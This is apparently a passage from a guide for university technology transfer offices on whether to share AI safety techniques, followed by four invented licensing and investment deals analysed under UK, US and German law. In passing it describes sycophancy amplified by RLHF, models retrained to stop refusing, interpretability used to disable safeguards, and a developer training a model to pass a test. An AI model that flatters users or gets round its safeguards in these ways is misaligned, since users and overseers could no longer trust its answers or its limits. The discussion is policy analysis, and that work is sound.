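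A consent term in the licence is usually stronger than one attached to shares. It still applies if the university's stake shrinks or is sold, and a buyer who wants the spinout's technology has to comply with it. But if the spinout has trained its own model since leaving the university, it owns those weights outright. The licence covers them only if it includes a term to that effect, which most investors would refuse to accept.

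## Deciding whether to share or restrict safety techniques

A university group finds a cheap way to train models to deceive their users less often. A large American developer offers $3 million for exclusive rights. A laboratory in Shanghai asks for the code, and the doctoral student who wrote most of it wants to post everything online before a conference. No control list covers the method and the funder does not object, so the university may choose any of these options.

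Deciding whether to share a safety technique is difficult because it can do good almost no matter who uses it, and withholding it may leave other people's models more dangerous than necessary. But some techniques also make a model more useful to an army or a criminal, and a few show how to get dangerous help from it.

### Who wants to share, and who is wary

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and Tsinghua University, worked on *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They describe research on managing AI's risks as often an "area of mutual interest", and compare it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for customers. They argue that misuse and malfunctions cross borders, and that a few notorious accidents could turn the public against the whole technology.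 They make an exception for "sensitive intellectual property", which covers much of what a technology transfer office handles.

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), by the deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua, also calls for practical cooperation alongside competition. On the American side, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues for selective sharing. If a method would make a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", Sheehan thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

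*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, argues for caution in sharing safety techniques. It warns that many safety methods can also improve a model's abilities, and that better "seatbelts and brakes" could encourage a rival to drive faster. For example, an army might put a model into a weapon sooner if it could control the model better. The commentary favours discussing risk management and incident reporting with China rather than technical methods.

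Supporters of sharing safety techniques and supporters of restricting them both cite the US handling of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks, which were then simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. But the US later decided against sharing the technology with Pakistan, because officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness if they were safer.

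RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same methods anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter. That is plausible if AI progress speeds up. But withholding a method would also delay the safeguard by the same few months, so the argument holds only where the gain in capability matters more than the gain in safety.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses research topics for four risks: cooperation might advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let a partner plant a hidden flaw in a shared system. The paper rates two areas as easier than the rest: verification, such as checking how much computing power a training run used, and writing shared protocols, such as those for reporting incidents. In both, the parties can mostly confirm or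 write down what they already know. Shared infrastructure and tests of models carry more risk.

This ranking is based on argument, since nobody has measured how much leaks through each kind of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues also did not assess training methods or interpretability as separate areas, and universities do a lot of research on both.

### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The best-known early demonstration with a general language model came from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with GPT-3, which wrote fluently but often ignored what users had asked for. With about 40 contractors, they worked in three steps:

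1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model learned to predict these rankings.
3. The team used the predictions as a score and trained the first model, by trial and error, to raise it.

Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The final stage of training the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. The safety method used to train InstructGPT therefore made a model far more useful with less than 2% of the original training compute.

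The small model had not improved at everything. The raters judged answers to requests typical of OpenAI's customers, and the training lowered scores on some standard tests of reading and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in reversed much of that loss. InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions more readily, writing much more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. This supports RAND's point that RLHF can instil whatever values the trainer wants, including a ruling party's ideology.

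People disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong soon after ChatGPT's release, one commenter credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and guessed that the product had brought in the equivalent of $10 billion of investment in AI research. Another replied that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well, and guessed that without ChatGPT's release, progress would have been one to four weeks slower. Neither could test these guesses, because they depend on what would have happened without RLHF or ChatGPT.

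Later research has found that RLHF can teach a model to flatter, because people tend to reward answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how this happens and proposes a change to training that prevents RLHF from increasing flattery. RLHF may not be the whole cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training made flattery worse, while larger size and training in reasoning made models more resistant. A recipient who gets only the original method also gets its flaw, which is a reason to share corrections at least as widely as the method itself.

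OpenAI has also shown that training for good behaviour can have wide effects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. The model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests than one trained with the same computing power on only the usual data, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. It also refused 2.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 1.5% for the other model.

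The model also became more capable. Its score on a test of realistic software engineering rose from 23.4% to 30.5%, and its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 71.5% to 76.2%. These scores come from different tests, so they can't be turned into a strict ratio, but they look very different from Sheehan's 25 to 2. A government that refused to share any safety method with a noticeable effect on capability would have to withhold this one.

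Other methods reduce a model's general performance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a way of shaping a model's behaviour through the text about AI included early in its training, and found that average scores on general tests fell by two to four points. The university therefore has to measure each method's effect rather than infer it from the "safety" label.

Which part of the OpenAI method improved alignment also matters for the licence. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the gains in alignment disappeared. The gains depended on the criteria for scoring answers, so a university that shared a similar dataset without those criteria would have shared very little of what made the method effective.

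### Interpretability

A developer who receives an interpretability tool might use it to look inside a model for signs of deception that ordinary tests miss, or to adjust one behaviour without retraining the model.

Interpretability research has occasionally led to better models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, finds that such research had historically done little for capability, but lists some exceptions. The discovery of "induction heads", parts of a language model that detect a repeated pattern and continue it, inspired new model designs. A technique for reading a model's provisional answer partway through its calculations led to methods that save computation by stopping the model early when the answer is already clear. RAND worries about efficiency gains like these because they help developers who are short of chips, including Chinese companies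 under US export controls.

These are a few cases from a large field, and the engineers who built the new designs still had a lot of work to do after reading the research. It would be hard to predict which interpretability papers will contribute to new designs, so a university that tried to withhold the risky ones would mostly withhold harmless ones.

Misuse is easier to foresee. Someone who learns which part of a model makes it refuse dangerous requests may be able to disable that part. The 2024 review warns that the same techniques could serve harmful as well as beneficial purposes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a newer survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list malicious exploitation among the field's risks. They are also unsure whether current methods are good enough to catch the failures that matter most. The harm from withholding an interpretability tool is therefore as uncertain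 as the harm from releasing it.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

A developer without good tests may release a dangerous model by mistake. Sheehan considers methods for such testing among the most valuable things the US and China could exchange, but notes that testing for an ability can be close to building it.

The line between techniques that are safe to share and those that are risky is hardest to draw for elicitation, which means getting the best possible performance out of a model during a test. Testers need it because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. But an instruction that brings out a hidden ability in the laboratory will do the same for anyone else. Bucknall and colleagues give the harmless example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its results on many tasks. Some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

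The test questions carry a different risk. RAND points out that a developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack, though it gives no case in which this happened. The university should still treat the questions as sensitive, because reinforcement learning needs hard questions with reliable marking.

A study's overall result is often safer to publish than the test materials behind it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can help people with little training in biology match or outperform experts on computer-based tasks. The researchers recognised that publishing this finding might attract people who would misuse it. They published it anyway, under a principle they call "informed openness", because hiding it would have left governments and biosecurity specialists unprepared. Officials could act on the finding without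 seeing the most sensitive questions or the instructions that produced the best answers.

When many companies need a test but few should have a copy of it, a university can also run the test for them and return only the scores. Bucknall and colleagues describe early experiments with secure systems that keep the test data private.

### Safeguards that are hard to remove

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it, and a little retraining is often enough to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering the training data. A recipient who uses this method gets a model that is worse at a few dangerous subjects and about as good at everything else.

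*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that language models trained on filtered data resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 300 million tokens of further training. That was much better than earlier safeguards, but 300 million tokens is tiny compared with the trillions that developers use to train a large model.

Filtering has a similar weakness in specialised models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered out data on viruses. This made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Further training on the removed data restored the lost ability. Larger models needed more resources to retrain, but even the largest needed only a modest amount. The filter would hinder someone who lacked the data or skill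 to retrain the model, but it would not stop a competent laboratory.

Sharing these methods therefore does little to strengthen a rival's models, and the Singapore Consensus lists shared filters among its priorities. Open-weight models make the need more urgent because, by its estimate, they are only three to 12 months behind the best closed models. The one sensitive part of the method is the list of what a filter removes, since a precise list of dangerous material could show people what to look for. The university can publish the technique and its results while giving the detailed list only to developers it has checked.

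### Three questions for each technique

These cases suggest a test that a university can apply to each item in its inventory.

To find out whether a safety method also raises capability, the researchers should train or run the same model with and without it, using equal computing power, and compare the results on ordinary tasks and safety tests. They should also consider whether the recipient could get the same improvement from published work.

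To decide whether a safety technique exposes a hazard, the university should examine its parts separately, because the danger usually lies in one of them, such as a set of questions or a list of removed data. It should withhold any part that a stranger could use to obtain a dangerous ability or disable a safeguard, even if the rest is harmless.

**Would withholding the technique leave others less safe?** The answer depends on who lacks a comparable safeguard and how soon they would develop one themselves. This question is the hardest of the three to answer with evidence, so the university should write down its reasons and ask someone who gains nothing from the deal to review them.

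| Technique | Raises capability? | Exposes a hazard? | Others less safe without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Often, mostly by making a model more useful | Rarely | Yes for a new correction; the basic method is already public |
| Interpretability | Occasionally, through more efficient designs | Sometimes, if it shows how to disable a safeguard | Uncertain |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Mainly through elicitation | Often, in the questions and elicitation methods | Yes, if developers have no other good test |
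| Safeguards that are hard to remove | Little | Sometimes, in the list of removed material | Yes, especially for open-weight models |

A hazard should usually outweigh the other two answers, because nobody can take back what has been published. A gain in capability deserves less weight, because nearly every safety method that companies want to adopt improves their product in some way. Ouyang and colleagues argued that developers may not adopt a method that makes models much worse. A university that shared only methods with no commercial value would be sharing the ones developers are least likely to use.

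### Publishing, open licences and exclusive licences

Publication suits a method that exposes no hazard, because it reaches developers the university has never heard of and lets other researchers find mistakes. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that computer security specialists overwhelmingly support open research on dual-use tools, because people need to study a harm to defend against it. The comparison with computer security is limited because a software company can fix a published flaw with an update, but nobody can update every copy of a model's weights that people have already downloaded.

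There is a middle course between publishing hazardous parts and withholding them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) discusses "structured access", in which approved researchers use a sensitive system through a monitored online service that checks their identity and records what they do. Biologists faced similar questions at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and in the 2011 dispute over bird flu experiments. Critics object that restricted access concentrates power and may slow the search for countermeasures. Their objection is strongest when one company controls access, so it would be better for a public body or a group of universities to control it.

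If a university has patented a method, a developer can read the published version and still have no right to use it. An open licence can grant that right. Some standard open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, expressly include patent rights, while others don't mention them. The university should choose a licence that includes them. It should also leave the hazardous parts out of the release, because a clause forbidding misuse won't stop a criminal.

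**Exclusive licences** can do the most damage to safety. A patent application makes the safety method public, so a hostile laboratory can read it and probably ignore the patent. Law-abiding competitors can't use the method without permission in any country where the patent is in force, even if they invented it independently. An exclusive licence to code alone is less harmful, since copyright doesn't stop a competitor from writing its own version of the same idea.

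Nobody has measured how often exclusive licences keep AI safeguards out of use. But the Singapore Consensus finds that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, which suggests that adoption is already a problem. Exclusive licences would make it worse by limiting each licensed safeguard to one developer.

There are honest reasons to grant exclusivity. A small company may need to spend years turning an interpretability tool into a reliable product, and investors may refuse to pay for that if a larger company could copy it. The university can meet this need without giving up control of the method everywhere:

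- It can limit exclusivity to one product or industry, and to a few years.
- It can keep the right to license the method to any developer that wants to use it to make its own models safer, at a fixed and modest fee.
- It can end the exclusivity if the company hasn't put the method into use by an agreed date.

A method that costs little to adopt, such as RLHF, rarely needs even this much protection. For a hazardous test, the university could limit the number of copies by placing the test with an independent tester under a confidentiality agreement. Giving one developer exclusive rights would limit copies just as well, but that developer could train its models to pass the test, and its competitors would have no access to it.

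The group with the honesty training method should therefore publish it under an open licence if its measurements show only a modest gain in capability and no hazard. The doctoral student can then post the code, and the Shanghai laboratory can download it like anyone else. The American developer will probably withdraw its $3 million offer, though it may still pay the inventors to help adapt the method to its models.

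## Four sample deals under UK, US and EU law

The four deals are invented. Each goes through the whole decision three times, with the university in Britain, in the US and in Germany. Germany stands in for the EU because national law still determines most of the answers in EU countries, and France and Italy appear where their answers would differ. The answers are based on the law in December 2026. The EU's new screening regulation, which applies from 17 January 2028, changes one of the twelve answers.

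Some facts are the same in all four deals. The model is general-purpose, has 70 billion parameters and took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Nobody designed it for hacking, and neither the model nor any of the code is on a control list. No buyer or sponsor is on a restricted list, and the officer has found no sign of military use.

### A code licence for a Chinese robotics firm

A university group has written interpretability code that finds the parts of a model behind a given behaviour, and fine-tuning code that adjusts only those parts. It has published neither. A robotics firm in Shenzhen offers £400,000 and a 3% royalty for an exclusive licence, and would take no shares.

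**In the UK**, the university needs no export licence, but the deal counts as acquiring an asset under the National Security and Investment Act. Notifying the government is voluntary, but ministers can call the deal in for review. Because the buyer is Chinese and the code is unpublished, the university should notify and send nothing until it has an answer, which typically takes about two months. Manchester lost its vision-sensor licensing deal because of how the technology might later be used, and code that makes robots easier to control raises the same concern.

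The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how for intellectual property* (2026) records a later ministerial decision about another university, Birmingham, and the company Lace Lithography AS. The technology uses beams of atoms to make advanced chips, so the case is a poor guide to how ministers would treat AI code. But it shows that ministers may review a university's deal over patents and know-how even when nobody is buying a company.

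**In the US**, the university lost the fundamental research exclusion for this code by choosing to sell it instead of publishing it. The code is therefore subject to the export regulations, but as an EAR99 item it can go to an unlisted Chinese firm without a licence. CFIUS has no American business to review. The university must report the contract to the Education Department, because £400,000 is well above the $250,000 threshold, and to the National Science Foundation if it holds that agency's grants, but neither report gives anyone the power to stop the deal.

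If the university took shares instead of the royalty, the outbound investment rules would apply. If the firm develops AI for controlling robots, the university would have to report any shares it took this month. The Treasury Department's October proposal would generally prohibit taking such shares once it takes effect.

**In Germany**, the code needs no export authorisation, and a single licence from a public university does not count as buying a business. Only a funder might stop the deal. If Horizon Europe paid for the work and the call reserved a right to object, the university has to notify the funding body and wait up to 60 days, because the licence is exclusive and the firm is in China. An Italian spinout selling the same rights might have to notify its government first.

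### A Gulf state fund buys 26% of a spinout

The spinout sells the model as an assistant for office work and programming. A fund owned by a Gulf government will buy new shares carrying 26% of the votes and appoint one of the five directors.

**In the UK**, the purchase takes the fund's stake above 25%, so the fund must get approval before completion if the spinout's work falls within the 2021 definition of AI. An office assistant may fall outside that definition. But programming assistants also find security flaws, and if the spinout is developing that ability, it is arguably working on cyber security. Completing the purchase without a required approval would make it void, so the fund should treat approval as mandatory and allow about two months for it.

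The revised definition would answer the question once in force. The UK government also proposed adding certain cloud service providers to the data infrastructure sector, so a spinout that sells access to its model from its own servers should check the definition of that sector as well as the one for AI.

**In the US**, the parties must file with CFIUS if the spinout is a "TID" business, because the fund is state-owned and its stake is above 25%. The unlisted model doesn't make the spinout a TID business, but encryption software or a large set of health records might. If it has neither, the parties don't have to file, and CFIUS can review the purchase only if it gives the fund control. One director out of five probably doesn't give it control, but a veto over the budget or the choice of chief executive could. The founders should classify all of their software before they negotiate the fund's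 rights.

**In Germany**, approval is probably mandatory today. The stake is above the 20% threshold, so the need for approval depends on whether the model fits the German list of sensitive AI. A model that writes both code and convincing messages could plausibly automate cyber attacks or impersonation. The list also requires that the model can optimise itself, which is less clear, so the fund should ask the economics ministry.

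From 17 January 2028, the question becomes whether the model is suitable for developing a defence application. A good programming model very likely is, so approval would be mandatory whether or not the model can optimise itself. The fund's owner also matters under the new rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires Germany to notify the other member states and the Commission of any such purchase by an investor that a foreign government controls. The calendar would look like this:

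1. On day 0 the fund files a complete application.
2. By day 15 Germany notifies the other governments and the Commission.
3. By day 35 other governments send any comments.
4. By day 45 the Commission sends any opinion, and Germany finishes its initial review.

These dates assume that Germany uses its full 15 days and that nobody asks for more information. If the Commission asks, it has 25 days from receiving the answer to give its opinion, and Germany normally has to wait for that opinion before deciding. A founder who needs the money within two months should allow for this possible delay.

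Germany would have to consider whether the fund is likely to pursue its home government's policy aims, and whether that country's law could force the fund to share information with intelligence services. Germany could then approve the purchase but change the board arrangements, limit the fund's votes or restrict its access to the technology. If the spinout needs cash more than advice, the fund might keep its 26% stake but lose access to the model weights.

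The new regulation doesn't apply to a purchase that is complete by 17 January 2028, or that a government is already screening on that day. It does apply if the parties sign in December 2027 but don't file until February 2028.

### A research contract with a publication veto

A foreign electronics company offers $2 million for two years of research on the model. The university hasn't released the weights and doesn't plan to. The contract lets the company stop any publication, and three of its engineers will work in the laboratory with full access to the weights.

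**In the UK**, ministers can call in the contract because the engineers' access lets the company use an asset that it couldn't use before. Nobody has to notify the government, but if the university decides to, it should do so before the engineers get their passwords. An engineer who takes a copy home is exporting an unlisted item, which needs no licence. Some engineers may need clearance from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they travel, depending on their nationality and subject.

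**In the US**, the veto ends the fundamental research exclusion for the results the company can hold back. Showing the engineers the source code is then a deemed export, and showing them the weights may be one too. Neither needs a licence here, because both items are EAR99. The university should still classify the weights before the visit, because this conclusion would not hold for a listed model. It must also report the contract to the Education Department.

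**In Germany**, no authority has to approve the contract. The purchase-based rules don't apply because the company pays for research but gets no role in managing an undertaking. The new regulation won't change that. The weights aren't on a control list, so only the catch-all controls on weapons and military use could apply.

Sponsors often want computing time too, and American law could then affect the British and German universities. Suppose the company has its headquarters in China and the contract gives it the use of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which is above the limit of about 760 in November's rule on remote access. Services that were already running at that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security. Splitting the work between two campuses may not help because, according to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies across data centres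 that share their workloads as a single system. The rule concerns chips that have left the US, so an American university running the same project at home would not need this licence.

### An open release, then a job offer

The university posts the model's weights and inference code on a public site under an open licence. Three months later a foreign company trains an adapter for the model, puts the result in its own product, and hires the lead author.

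**In the UK**, the university can post unlisted weights without an export licence. The company's download might count as acquiring an asset, so the government could in theory call it in for review, but the Act does not cover the job.

**In the US**, the dual-use regulations don't apply to the weights and code because they are published, and neither CFIUS nor the outbound programme covers a salaried job. **In Germany**, nobody needs approval for the release, the adapter or the move.

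Under UK, US and EU law, the university can usefully act only before it posts the files. It should check that no part of the release is on a control list, that no sponsor owns any of it, and that the group has tested the model for dangerous abilities.

The release doesn't cover unpublished material such as the training code. If the lead author later sends that code to the new employer, that is a separate transfer. The university may own the code, and in Britain the company's use of it could be a new acquisition that ministers can call in for review. A simple precaution is for the university to list in an exit interview what the author may not take, though the list can't cover what the author remembers.

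### The twelve results

"Possible" means that a government can review the deal, but nobody has to seek its approval first. Reports filed after a deal don't count as approval.

| Deal | University in | Approval in December 2026 | Deciding rule | Who acts, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code licence | UK | Possible | National Security and Investment Act, assets | University or firm can notify, before the code moves |
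| Code licence | US | None | EAR99 export to an unlisted firm | University checks the firm before sending, then reports the contract |
| Code licence | Germany | None, unless a Horizon Europe funder can object | Grant terms | University notifies the funder and waits up to 60 days |
| Gulf fund | UK | Treat as mandatory | National Security and Investment Act, companies | Fund, before completion |
| Gulf fund | US | Possible if the fund gets control; mandatory if the spinout is a TID business | CFIUS rules | Fund and spinout, at least 30 days before closing if mandatory |
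| Gulf fund | Germany | Probably mandatory. **From 17 January 2028:** mandatory if the model suits defence work | German law, then also the EU regulation | Fund, before closing |
| Research contract | UK | Possible | National Security and Investment Act, assets | University or sponsor can notify, before staff get access |
| Research contract | US | None | EAR99 deemed export | University classifies the weights before the visit, then reports the contract |
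| Research contract | Germany | None | Unlisted item, no investment | University checks the intended use before the visit |
| Open release | UK | Possible in theory for the download; none for the job | National Security and Investment Act, assets | University, before posting |
| Open release | US | None | Published material | University, before posting |
| Open release | Germany | None | Unlisted item | University, before posting |

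### Changing one fact in each deal

**The fund buys 24% instead of 26%.** In the UK, the fund no longer needs approval before buying, and the purchase can't be void. Ministers can still call it in, since a 24% holder with a director probably has material influence. In the US, the rule for state investors no longer applies, so a spinout with listed software might avoid a mandatory filing, but not if exporting that software to the fund would require a licence. Nothing changes for the spinout without listed software.

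Nothing changes in Germany either, because the threshold there is 20%. In France, where it is 25%, the fund would need approval for a 26% stake in a company whose AI is meant for a sensitive use, but not for a 24% stake. The EU regulation will not remove this difference between the two countries, because governments will still set their own thresholds.

**The released model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.** This wouldn't make approval necessary in Britain, the United States or Germany. Neither British nor American law has a compute threshold for releasing weights. In Germany, the model would be presumed to have systemic risk under the AI Act, and a university that counts as its provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission can't use that notice to block the release.

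The same change matters more to the Gulf fund. From 2028 a spinout developing a model above the threshold needs approval for the fund's purchase even if it can show that the model is useless for defence, unless it persuades the Commission that the model has no systemic risk. The total includes later training, so the spinout could cross the line while the parties are still negotiating:

(10²⁵ − 6.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ (6 × 70 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.8 × 10¹² tokens

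Training on another 8.8 trillion tokens, more than half as many as in the original run, would be expensive but possible for a company that has just raised money. The lawyers should therefore ask about planned training as well as past training.

**The sponsor gets a 60-day review instead of a veto.** The three approval answers stay the same. In Britain, the reason for a call-in was the engineers' access to the weights, which they still have. In the US, if the review only lets the company look for its own confidential information or for inventions to patent, the exclusion again covers the results the group intends to publish, and the professor can discuss them with foreign colleagues without classifying them first. It still doesn't cover the weights, because the university never meant to publish them.

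If the deal covers a hacking model on the control list, the new clause would matter a great deal to an American group. The group could share its unpublished results freely under the 60-day review, but under the veto it might need a licence to show them to a foreign student. British and German groups would gain much less because their exemptions don't cover unpublished software on the control list.

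**The robotics firm is on the US Entity List.** US law would otherwise require no licence, but if the firm's entry covers EAR99 items, as many do, the university must get one from the Commerce Department before it sends the code or lets the inventors explain it. Commerce refuses many such applications. The university could lawfully publish the code for everyone, including the firm, but would then have little left to sell exclusively.

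The American list doesn't bind a British or German university that wrote all the code itself. If a co-author in the US contributed an unpublished part, that part may still be subject to American rules, and sending it on to Shenzhen could require an American licence. The listing is also a warning about military use, so a British university should consult the Export Control Joint Unit as well as notifying under the investment Act. A German university should ask its export authority whether China counts as being under an arms embargo, since the EU's 1989 embargo is a political declaration.

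If the listed company is the firm's majority owner and not the firm itself, the need for a licence can depend on the date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule on companies owned by listed ones only through 10 January 2027. Until then, the owner's listing alone doesn't create a licence requirement. If Commerce lets the suspension lapse, an American university that delivers the code in December 2026 could need a licence for the help its inventors promised for February 2027, so the contract should let the university stop work without paying damages.
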